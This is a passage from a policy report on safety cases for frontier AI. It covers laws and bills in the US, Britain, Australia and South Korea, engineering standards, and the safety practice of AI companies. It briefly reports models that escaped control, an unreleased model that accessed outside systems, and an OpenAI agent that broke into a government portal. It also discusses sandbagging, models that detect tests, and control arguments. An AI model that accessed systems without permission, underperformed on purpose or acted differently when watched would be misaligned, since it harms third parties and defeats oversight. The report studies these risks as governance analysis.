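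The law also bars auditors from checking their own work, and from assigning anyone to the audit who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company within the past 12 months. Legislators weakened the rule against auditors taking a job with the company. An earlier version would have barred this until a year after the audit, but the final text bars it only while they are working on the audit.

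### Disclosure first, or checking first

Other states have copied the California model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has followed with a similar framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also identifies signs of an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies implement and publish.

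Singer and colleagues argue for starting with disclosure. They describe an evidence dilemma in which acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. In their view, the state should let companies design their own risk management, since companies hold much of the technical expertise, but make them disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies would then verify the claims, and later laws could draw on what everyone has learned. They call this "trust but verify", describe SB 53 as a "critical first step", and expect stronger laws to follow.

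Singer and colleagues explain why California avoided detailed technical rules, but their argument is less convincing about verification. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue and requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it gives neither the power to test a model or make a company show how it reached a conclusion. The law mentions verifiability only where it tells the Department of Technology how to revise the law's definitions, so that outsiders can work out which companies and models are covered. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California must become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

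Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued in a 16 September letter to US Senate leaders that disclosure alone will keep falling short. They cited that summer's incidents and said companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also said neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping their own commitments. They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits.

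The coalition's complaint also gives reason to doubt that disclosure will produce evidence for future laws. If companies publish summaries that nobody can check, legislators will learn mainly what the companies concluded. The letter is weaker on standards, because it does not specify what a binding standard for a frontier model should contain. The difficulty of specifying this led Singer and colleagues to favour flexibility.

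A legislature could meet the letter's two demands separately, though, by making audits mandatory now and setting technical standards later. An auditor does not need a government standard to check whether a company ran the tests it describes, reported them accurately and followed its own framework. Auditors would catch a company that misreports its results, but not one that sets itself a low standard and honestly reports meeting it.

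### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what a developer would have to submit and who would judge it.

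| Proposal | What the developer would submit | Who would judge it | What failure would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, as of the July version | Independent verification organisations, under the new regulator | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards to fail |
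| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model, for evaluation and approval before release | Independent verification organisations, with the final approval resting with the government | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Each model, for testing before internal or external use | Government evaluators working inside the company, against government standards | The Commerce Secretary could block the release |

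Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the regime for oil platforms, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues wanted. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could apparently be released unless the government intervened, so officials would have to quickly find any weakness in the developer's case themselves.

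The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since the summer. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July (*Congress moves at tech pace*). In that version, a developer's duties grew with its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

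The treatment of state law has changed most. The original draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed at AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By July the sponsors had narrowed this to state laws on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addressed, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The narrower version could still have displaced much of SB 53, which deals with those risks. None of the three proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to write documents for both state and federal governments. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

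Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models, so the regulator would depend less on the developer's account of its own results. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to them. A company would then have to show that its whole research programme stayed within those limits, a broader claim than that one model is safe. The draft has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy.

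Anthropic has circulated a fourth text to lawmakers, a discussion draft that Politico published on 16 October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. If that is right, a developer with a poor safety case for its model would have less to fear under Anthropic's bill than under no bill.

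Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House's SI Force, a body that deals with advanced AI, has set a shorter deadline for outside checks, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. California's criteria for recognising such auditors are due a year later, and its register of them a year after that.

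## What Britain, Australia and South Korea require or propose

Britain requires safety cases in several hazardous industries, including offshore oil and nuclear power, but a company can release a frontier AI model there without giving the government any argument that it is safe. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government had still not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to regulate AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them.

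### The AI Security Institute

Britain has a testing body instead of a law. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It now has more than 100 specialists, who test models for dangerous abilities before and after release. The Institute mainly needs developers to give it early access to their models. It has also published templates for safety cases, but developers do not have to use them.

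The Institute's access to models before release depends on goodwill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI reported several weeks of talks with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" this access to the most powerful models (Narayan, 2026). By then the Institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Martino Lena noted that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that same autumn without giving the Institute access beforehand.

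The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the Institute is not a regulator. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. For example, the Institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). OpenAI could take that result into account, but the Institute could not order a delay or stronger safeguards.

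The burden of proof is also different. An offshore operator has to show that its platform is safe, whereas the Institute's testers have to find a danger. If they run out of time or ideas before finding one, the release goes ahead. Nobody is required to write a safety case, though the testers' results would be good evidence for a leaf claim in one.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has sought firmer powers through a bill that protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI, for instance by having near misses identified and reported. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's modest aim of helping the government understand how AI security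 incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as one under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith objects that ministers added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little chance to examine it.

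Both descriptions may be right, because a broad clause leaves the actual duties to later regulations. Even on Smith's reading, a developer would have to run tests but not argue that the results show the model is safe enough. A bill about essential services is also an awkward place to address other severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

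The inquiry behind *Guardrails for growth* began on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) lists the first witnesses: former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then the Institute and senior officials. Committee chair Liam Byrne said the officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

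The committee published its report on 18 November and identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five of them bear directly on safety cases:

- Britain has not defined acceptable harms or set thresholds for risk.
- The state has no statutory power to gain access to a model.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Developers do not have to provide safety evidence before release.
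- The state lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.

If Britain closed all five gaps, it would have a system close to its offshore regime. The developer would supply evidence before release, an independent body with a right of access would check it against a public standard, and the state could stop the model. Closing only some of the gaps would achieve much less. California, for example, already receives safety documents that no official has to verify. Without a threshold, a verifier could confirm that a company ran its tests properly but not that the remaining risk was acceptable.

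The committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept, and so where to set that threshold, "must ultimately rest with Government", which answers to Parliament. The EU's Code leaves this decision to each developer, subject to the AI Office's powers to intervene. Under the committee's approach, whoever writes a safety case would have to meet a limit that someone else had chosen. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues had the same arrangement in mind when they suggested numerical limits.

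The committee's summary does not use the term "safety case". It refers to the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release", without specifying who should receive the evidence or what it must establish. The wording matters because a developer could meet a demand for evidence with test results alone, but testing cannot provide proof, and a safety case requires something between the two.

Another of the ten gaps concerns open-weight models, whose release cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and run it. The authorities can suspend an oil platform's safety case if they lose confidence in it, but they cannot recall a model from people who have downloaded it. The safety case for an open-weight model would therefore have to hold for every later use and modification. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing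 more of these models. The remaining gaps concern companies' internal use, training and containment of models, incident reporting, liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act took a similar approach, and safety cases became one way for companies to show they were meeting their duties. But unless developers are also required to submit a safety case before release, a court might examine their reasoning only after someone had been hurt.

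*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. They would also struggle to write a safety case, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

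### The government's answer

In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were still considering the "full range of potential interventions". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for a global discussion during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He said that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage risk; and AI should serve the public good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

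Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with the principles. Burnham answered that the principles had come partly from conversations with leading laboratories, including Anthropic. An expert inside a laboratory may see everything that matters but be unable to share it, so Burnham's third principle would help the public only if the expert could also publish.

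The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law in a BBC interview on 6 December, which was not a formal response to the committee but dealt with the same proposals. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Constantin reports that Reynolds argued no country could pass such a law alone and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. He also thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive. Officials feared that the Institute could even lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, leaving the state with less of the safety evidence the law was meant to produce.

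Britain does depend on foreign developers, and the committee accepts that most of the leading ones are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures give Reynolds only limited support, because Britain had its 7% without a frontier AI law and the EU's figure was just four percentage points higher. The EU's figure could still rise, since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

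Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. How far a company would resist probably depends on the terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already signed the EU's Code, so sending a copy of each model report to London would take them little extra effort. A British power to refuse a release would be a greater burden, and Reynolds's warning is more plausible there. In his reported remarks, Reynolds did not distinguish between these requirements, although the law could require companies to submit a safety case without giving anyone the power to reject it.

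### Australia's announced duties

Australia's government has promised a law but has not published a bill. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, traces the decision to June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that developers of the most advanced models would have to:

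- keep their models secure during development and deployment;
- look for serious risks and manage them;
- let independent evaluators test their models;
- tell the government quickly about any significant incident;
- publish a framework for safety and security;
- revise their practices as standards change.

The government expects to legislate in early 2027 and to create an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties. It has not decided how large the penalties would be or the threshold at which the law would apply to a developer. It has also suggested a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm. These proposals are not binding unless Parliament passes them. Organisations that use AI already have duties under consumer, privacy and workplace safety law, but the government's guidance on adopting AI safely is voluntary for private companies.

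The published framework resembles the one required by California's SB 53, but the bill would also require independent evaluation, which SB 53 does not. However, none of the six duties requires the developer to write a report justifying the release of a particular model. If an evaluator found that a model could carry out part of a cyberattack, someone would still have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The bill could assign that task to the developer under the duty to manage serious risks, or leave it to the regulator.

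### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its main safety duty for frontier AI is in Article 32, which covers systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The developer must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

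The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users. Larger foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local agent, who is responsible for submitting the Article 32 results.

A developer has to report what it did about risk, but it doesn't have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could list its tests and safeguards without stating a top claim. Article 32 also doesn't require the minister to accept the results before the system goes into use. The minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. South Korea's law shows that a single country can put safety duties on foreign developers, but its small penalties make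 it a weak test of Reynolds's prediction that those developers would withhold their models.

The Act places separate duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. These companies must have a risk-management plan, arrange human oversight, and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. An ordinary model that screens job applicants can therefore fall under these duties while a far more capable general-purpose model does not.

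| Country | Binding status | Document owed | Reader | Power to refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No frontier AI safety duty; the Institute tests models by agreement | None | None required by law | None; Smith reads the October amendment as allowing sanctions on developers that refuse testing |
| Australia | Announced on 10 November 2026; law expected in early 2027 | Safety and security framework; incident notices | The public for the framework; the government for incidents | None announced; the planned regulator could impose penalties |
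| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 | Results of risk management under Article 32 | Minister of Science and ICT | No approval step; the minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation |

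## Writing the case: standards, templates and company practice

None of these laws and codes specifies how a developer should set out the argument that a model is safe. General standards cover the form of a safety case but leave most of the content to the writer. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues still identified the lack of relevant standards for frontier AI as a gap. Developers therefore work from researchers' templates and their own rules.

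### What the general standards settle

The broadest standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard for assurance cases, which use the same method as safety cases but can argue for any property of a system, such as security. Part 2 of the standard lists what a case must contain: a top claim, an argument, evidence, and the assumptions behind them. The writer may use any notation. The standard does not set quality requirements for these parts, so a case that supports a claim about a whole model with only one weak test could conform.

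The GSN Community Standard defines the symbols used in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and the ways to link them. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, maintains the standard. The symbols include marks for parts of an argument that the writer has not yet supported or still has to adapt to a particular system, so a reviewer can see at once where a diagram is unfinished. However, a diagram can follow the standard correctly and still present a bad argument.

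UL 4600 deals most directly with what a safety case should contain. This American standard, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles without a human driver. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics for the writer to address or give a reason for leaving out. It sets no limit on risk and lets the company choose its tests. The lists help because writers often overlook hazards. Engineers could write them because they know a lot about how vehicles crash. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is the EU Code's list of four risks.

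Feakins and colleagues point to another car standard, ISO 26262, which defines levels of safety integrity. Engineers assess a hazard, use that assessment to set the level a component must meet, and then show that the component meets it. The capability levels in AI companies' safety frameworks look similar, but each company defines its own. Feakins and colleagues suggest industry standards for these levels, but note that engineers have long had doubts about integrity levels too.

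Some developers want to write such standards themselves. When OpenAI announced its support for California's SB 813 and AB 1405, it said it would work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". It already cites ISO 42001 as an influence on its own framework. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company can meet it without arguing that any particular model is safe.

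### A template worked through: the cyber inability argument

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give writers a structure, in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, for arguing that a model is not capable enough to raise the risk of cyberattack unacceptably, even without safeguards. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understood the near-term risk fairly well.

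The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues state it in words rather than as a number because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical limit. They leave others to decide what is acceptable. The writer then divides the claim by type of harm, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The writer also has to support a side-claim that the list is complete and that the risks are still acceptable when added together. For example, five risks of just under 1% each could add up to almost 5%.

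The template develops only the cyber branch, which it splits into conventional and novel attacks. The split covers every attack, since an attack either resembles known ones or does not, but any unforeseen attack falls into the novel branch. The evidence for that branch is that the developer watches for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the case, and can take the model offline in an emergency.

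Feakins and colleagues found evidence without an argument in this branch. The fault goes beyond notation, because the evidence shows that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond, not that the model could not enable one. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two defeaters: the harm might happen faster than the response, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

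For conventional attacks, the developer writes "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must test at least the risk models that demand the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

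That inference can fail because a beginner may be unable to use suggestions that would save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues partly allow for this by also testing the model as an automated agent, since a skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than a person chatting with the model.

The proxy tasks for real attacks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how people at different skill levels perform without the model. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the tasks and security apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts solve 25% with the model's help, the claim holds. If they solve 45%, the model has raised them to a higher class of attacker and the claim fails.

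The argument finally rests on these leaf claims:

| Leaf claim | Evidence needed | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the right risk models | Research by recognised outside experts, or their review of the developer's work | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The tasks predict success in real attacks | Experiments and expert judgement | Evaluators may favour tasks the model fails; separate scores may miss abilities that work in combination |
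| The threshold marks a real difference in skill | Measured scores of people at each level | People in a study may lack an attacker's motivation |
| The model scored below the threshold | Test results and an independent review | The testers may have made errors |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of repeated attempts with better prompts, tools and extra training | Attackers may have better techniques or data |
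| The model did not underperform deliberately | Extra training on successful examples; steady trends across related models | The training may fail to bring out a hidden ability |

Only the fourth claim is about the score that a typical system card reports. The others give reasons to think the score is meaningful, and several depend on outsiders' judgement. The template also leaves some claims unsupported. For instance, it assumes that testers can underestimate a model only if they test it poorly or it deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"). Anyone who uses the template would have to defend these claims or admit that they are assumptions.

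### When the model has the capability

In 2024 developers could still make this argument for their best models. By August 2026 OpenAI had models at its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test, and the company paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards. The inability template is still useful for weaker models and for abilities a model still lacks, but no longer fits the cyber risks of the leading models.

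Buhl and colleagues expected that more dangerous systems would need arguments based on safeguards or on how the system behaves. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, outline an argument from safeguards, which they call a control argument. The writer concedes that the model could cause serious harm, then has to establish that:

- restrictions stop it from using the dangerous capability;
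- nobody will modify it so that it can;
- nobody will steal its weights.

An argument that relies on restrictions needs different evidence. Testers check whether a determined user can get past the restrictions and make the model break into a practice network, rather than whether the model can do so at all. The risk models from the inability template still apply, and the developer must still show that the testers tried hard enough. It must also show that its security is good enough, which matters less if the model is harmless in anyone's hands. This argument is very hard to make for an open-weight model because its weights are already public.

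What Clymer and colleagues called a trustworthiness argument relies on the model's behaviour rather than on restrictions. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI relied mainly on this argument when it released GPT-6 Astra. The writer must show that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in untested situations, which is difficult if the model can tell the two apart. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging and treated it as a hypothetical problem. In its 2026 guidelines for training, OpenAI tells staff to track whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.

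The change also affects when a developer needs the case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it, so a case written just before release would come too late.

### Reusable parts and whole systems

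Lee and colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, wanted to give teams without experience of safety cases a starting point. They reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types, and combined the types into four patterns.

| Pattern | Problem | How the argument works |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Some risks appear only in testing | Enforce limits on use, explain and fix each new hazard, then measure the risk that remains |
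| Marginal risk | No agreed measure of "safe" exists | Show that the system is no less safe than an accepted alternative |
| Continuous evolution | The model keeps changing | Control each update and compare the new version with the old |
| Threshold comparison | Several limits apply and may conflict | Show that the system meets the limits and justify how the writer ranks them |

To argue from marginal risk, the writer chooses in advance a margin, δ, for how much riskier the new system may be than its comparator. The writer must then show, with a stated level of statistical confidence, that the measured difference in risk, Δ, is no greater than δ. A hospital could use this pattern to compare an AI tool with the existing work of its staff, even if nobody had ever measured how safe that work was.

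The weakness is the model used for comparison, as it was with the EU Code's "similarly safe" models. One of Lee and colleagues' example arguments is that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. That follows only if those models are safe and the benchmarks cover the relevant dangers. Repeated comparisons with the previous version can also hide a decline. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse on a misuse test, a model could get ten points worse over ten updates and still pass every comparison. Comparing each update with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

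AI safety cases tend to rest on evidence from testing and observation. The review by Lee and colleagues lists about forty studies that explicitly use such evidence, and six that use "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour from its inner workings. This imbalance matters for the argument from behaviour, because tests alone cannot easily show why a model behaves well.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, a long-established centre of safety case research, starts from the system in which a model is used. BIG stands for balanced (safety weighed alongside values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (social, ethical and technical claims linked to one another) and grounded (built on established safety engineering).

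The safety case combines four arguments. The top one is an ethical argument that the benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed, so that no group bears only the risks. Below it, a system argument covers everything around the model, including other software and the people who oversee it. The system argument depends on an argument about a model built for one purpose, one about a general-purpose model, or both.

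Habli and colleagues illustrate the system argument with a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. To control the hazard of emergency services missing a fire, the engineers require the system to identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area, locate each one to within 200 metres, and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire starting. A false alarm could send firefighters to the wrong place, so the system may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The engineers then turn these figures into requirements for the model. If the system finds only 90% of the fires, a reviewer can see which requirement it fails and which hazard the requirement was meant to control.

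Frontier developers rarely have requirements of this kind, because they do not know every system that will use their model. Habli and colleagues reply that a general-purpose model does no harm on its own. Someone must also have a malicious aim and the means to carry it out, and a claim about a "dangerous capability" often assumes both. This is a good reason to state these assumptions, as Goemans and colleagues do when they specify an attacker and a target. But a company with millions of users cannot write a system argument for each use. Organisations that build on the model would have to write their own, and the developer would have to share its argument about the model so that they could attach it.

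### The York critique

Habli also wrote the critique published in March 2026, with Feakins and Morgan. They argue that work on frontier AI has borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without enough of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases by citing the approach's record in dangerous industries, but that record is relevant only if they also adopt the techniques those industries use.

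Feakins and colleagues' first complaint is that AI safety cases usually start from a catastrophe and the abilities that could bring it about, whereas safety engineers start from anything that could cause harm. They give the example of a model that has learned a goal its developers did not intend, and ask whether this becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. A narrow scope is legitimate if the writer states it, and California's law covers only catastrophic risk. However, a developer that records only potential catastrophes may miss the smaller failures that would have warned of one. Engineers keep a hazard log partly to catch these failures.

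Feakins and colleagues want one safety case to cover a system's whole life. They therefore object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, for separate cases covering stages such as pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They use the example of a model that could help with weapons to show why the stages are hard to separate. The model learns dangerous facts in pretraining, and the developer cannot remove them all. The developer therefore trains it to refuse dangerous requests and, because this works imperfectly, also has it reason about safety rules before answering. Someone in the company, the "risk owner", must then accept the remaining risk or pay for more safeguards. A reader who saw only the final refusal tests would not learn what the developer had tried earlier or why it stopped adding safeguards.

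They draw their alternative in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events: a model that helps with weapons and a model that hides its real aims. For each event, they divide the controls among development, deployment and the period afterwards. The diagram shows the whole life of a system, but its evidence comes from published research on various models, and two hazardous events are not enough to establish the top goal. It therefore illustrates the form of a safety case, much like the templates they criticise.

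Goemans and colleagues had already raised some of these points in 2024. They wrote that assurance also matters for decisions before deployment, such as whether to train a model, and suggested using established hazard analysis methods to check that the list of risks was complete. They developed neither idea, so the criticism that AI researchers neglect these subjects is fair. They also warned that older practice may not transfer well to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on such unpredictable systems.

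Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks the whole approach encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers making a proper safety case collect evidence throughout development. But if a company starts writing the case after deciding to release the model, Greenblatt's worry is justified.

### What companies require of themselves

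An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards were inadequate. The policies also said the companies intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. OpenAI has since published the most detailed rules for writing and reviewing safety cases.

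OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of this kind continues. It said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but stopped short of requiring one. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

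The review process is more definite. It applies before a training run starts or continues, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

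The dissenting report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer et al. proposed, but a colleague writes it instead of an outside expert. A colleague knows the system and can see confidential evidence, but may also be reluctant to delay a run the whole team has worked on for months. OpenAI tries to change the incentives by making the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case, and by counting safety in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

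The veto is a change from the Preparedness Framework, under which a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership may reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the guidelines, a single reviewer can stop a run that everyone else supports. However, all the listed veto-holders are executives, so the veto is more useful when the company's leaders disagree than when they share a mistake. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, extended the approach with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

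OpenAI uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. Published in May 2026, it serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU Code requires. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its own practice, including where it goes beyond the law. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. The legal document also has three tiers of cyber capability, while the Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, so a reader needs to check which scale a statement about a model refers to.

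In the legal document, OpenAI commits to recording why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification might stop holding, a commitment that closely follows the EU Code. It treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a minimum, because better tools may bring out more. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, rightly erring on the side of caution. But decisions about thresholds also reflect a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which readers cannot retrace unless OpenAI shows how much weight it gave to each piece of evidence.

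Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models together, which lets the company consider its internal use of AI and dangers that no single release creates. Each report explains how the models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and gives an overall judgement of the risk. Anthropic's February 2026 safety framework calls for a new report every three to six months. The reports make top-level claims, such as that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, which METR reviewed that October. A model introduced between reports still needs its own explanation of what has changed.

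Google DeepMind writes a safety case when a model reaches one of the "critical capability levels" defined in its framework, such as significantly helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A model below every level does not need a safety case, so the claim that it is below them gets no such review. That is an inability claim, and it depends on all the leaf claims that Goemans and colleagues set out.

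## Checking the argument: how prose hides faults

Outsiders often cannot check whether the premises of a safety case are true, because they lack access to the tests and records behind them. Checking whether the conclusion follows ought to be easier, since it takes only the document. But there is an argument that a reader of a prose case cannot do even that:

1. To verify that a conclusion follows, a reader must be able to identify every premise and every step.
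2. People who write ordinary prose leave some premises unstated and use some words in more than one sense.
3. The reader of a prose case therefore has to supply the missing premises and choose between the senses.
4. Two careful readers can do this differently, and so accept different arguments from the same text.
5. Each has then verified a reconstruction, which may not be the argument the developer relied on.

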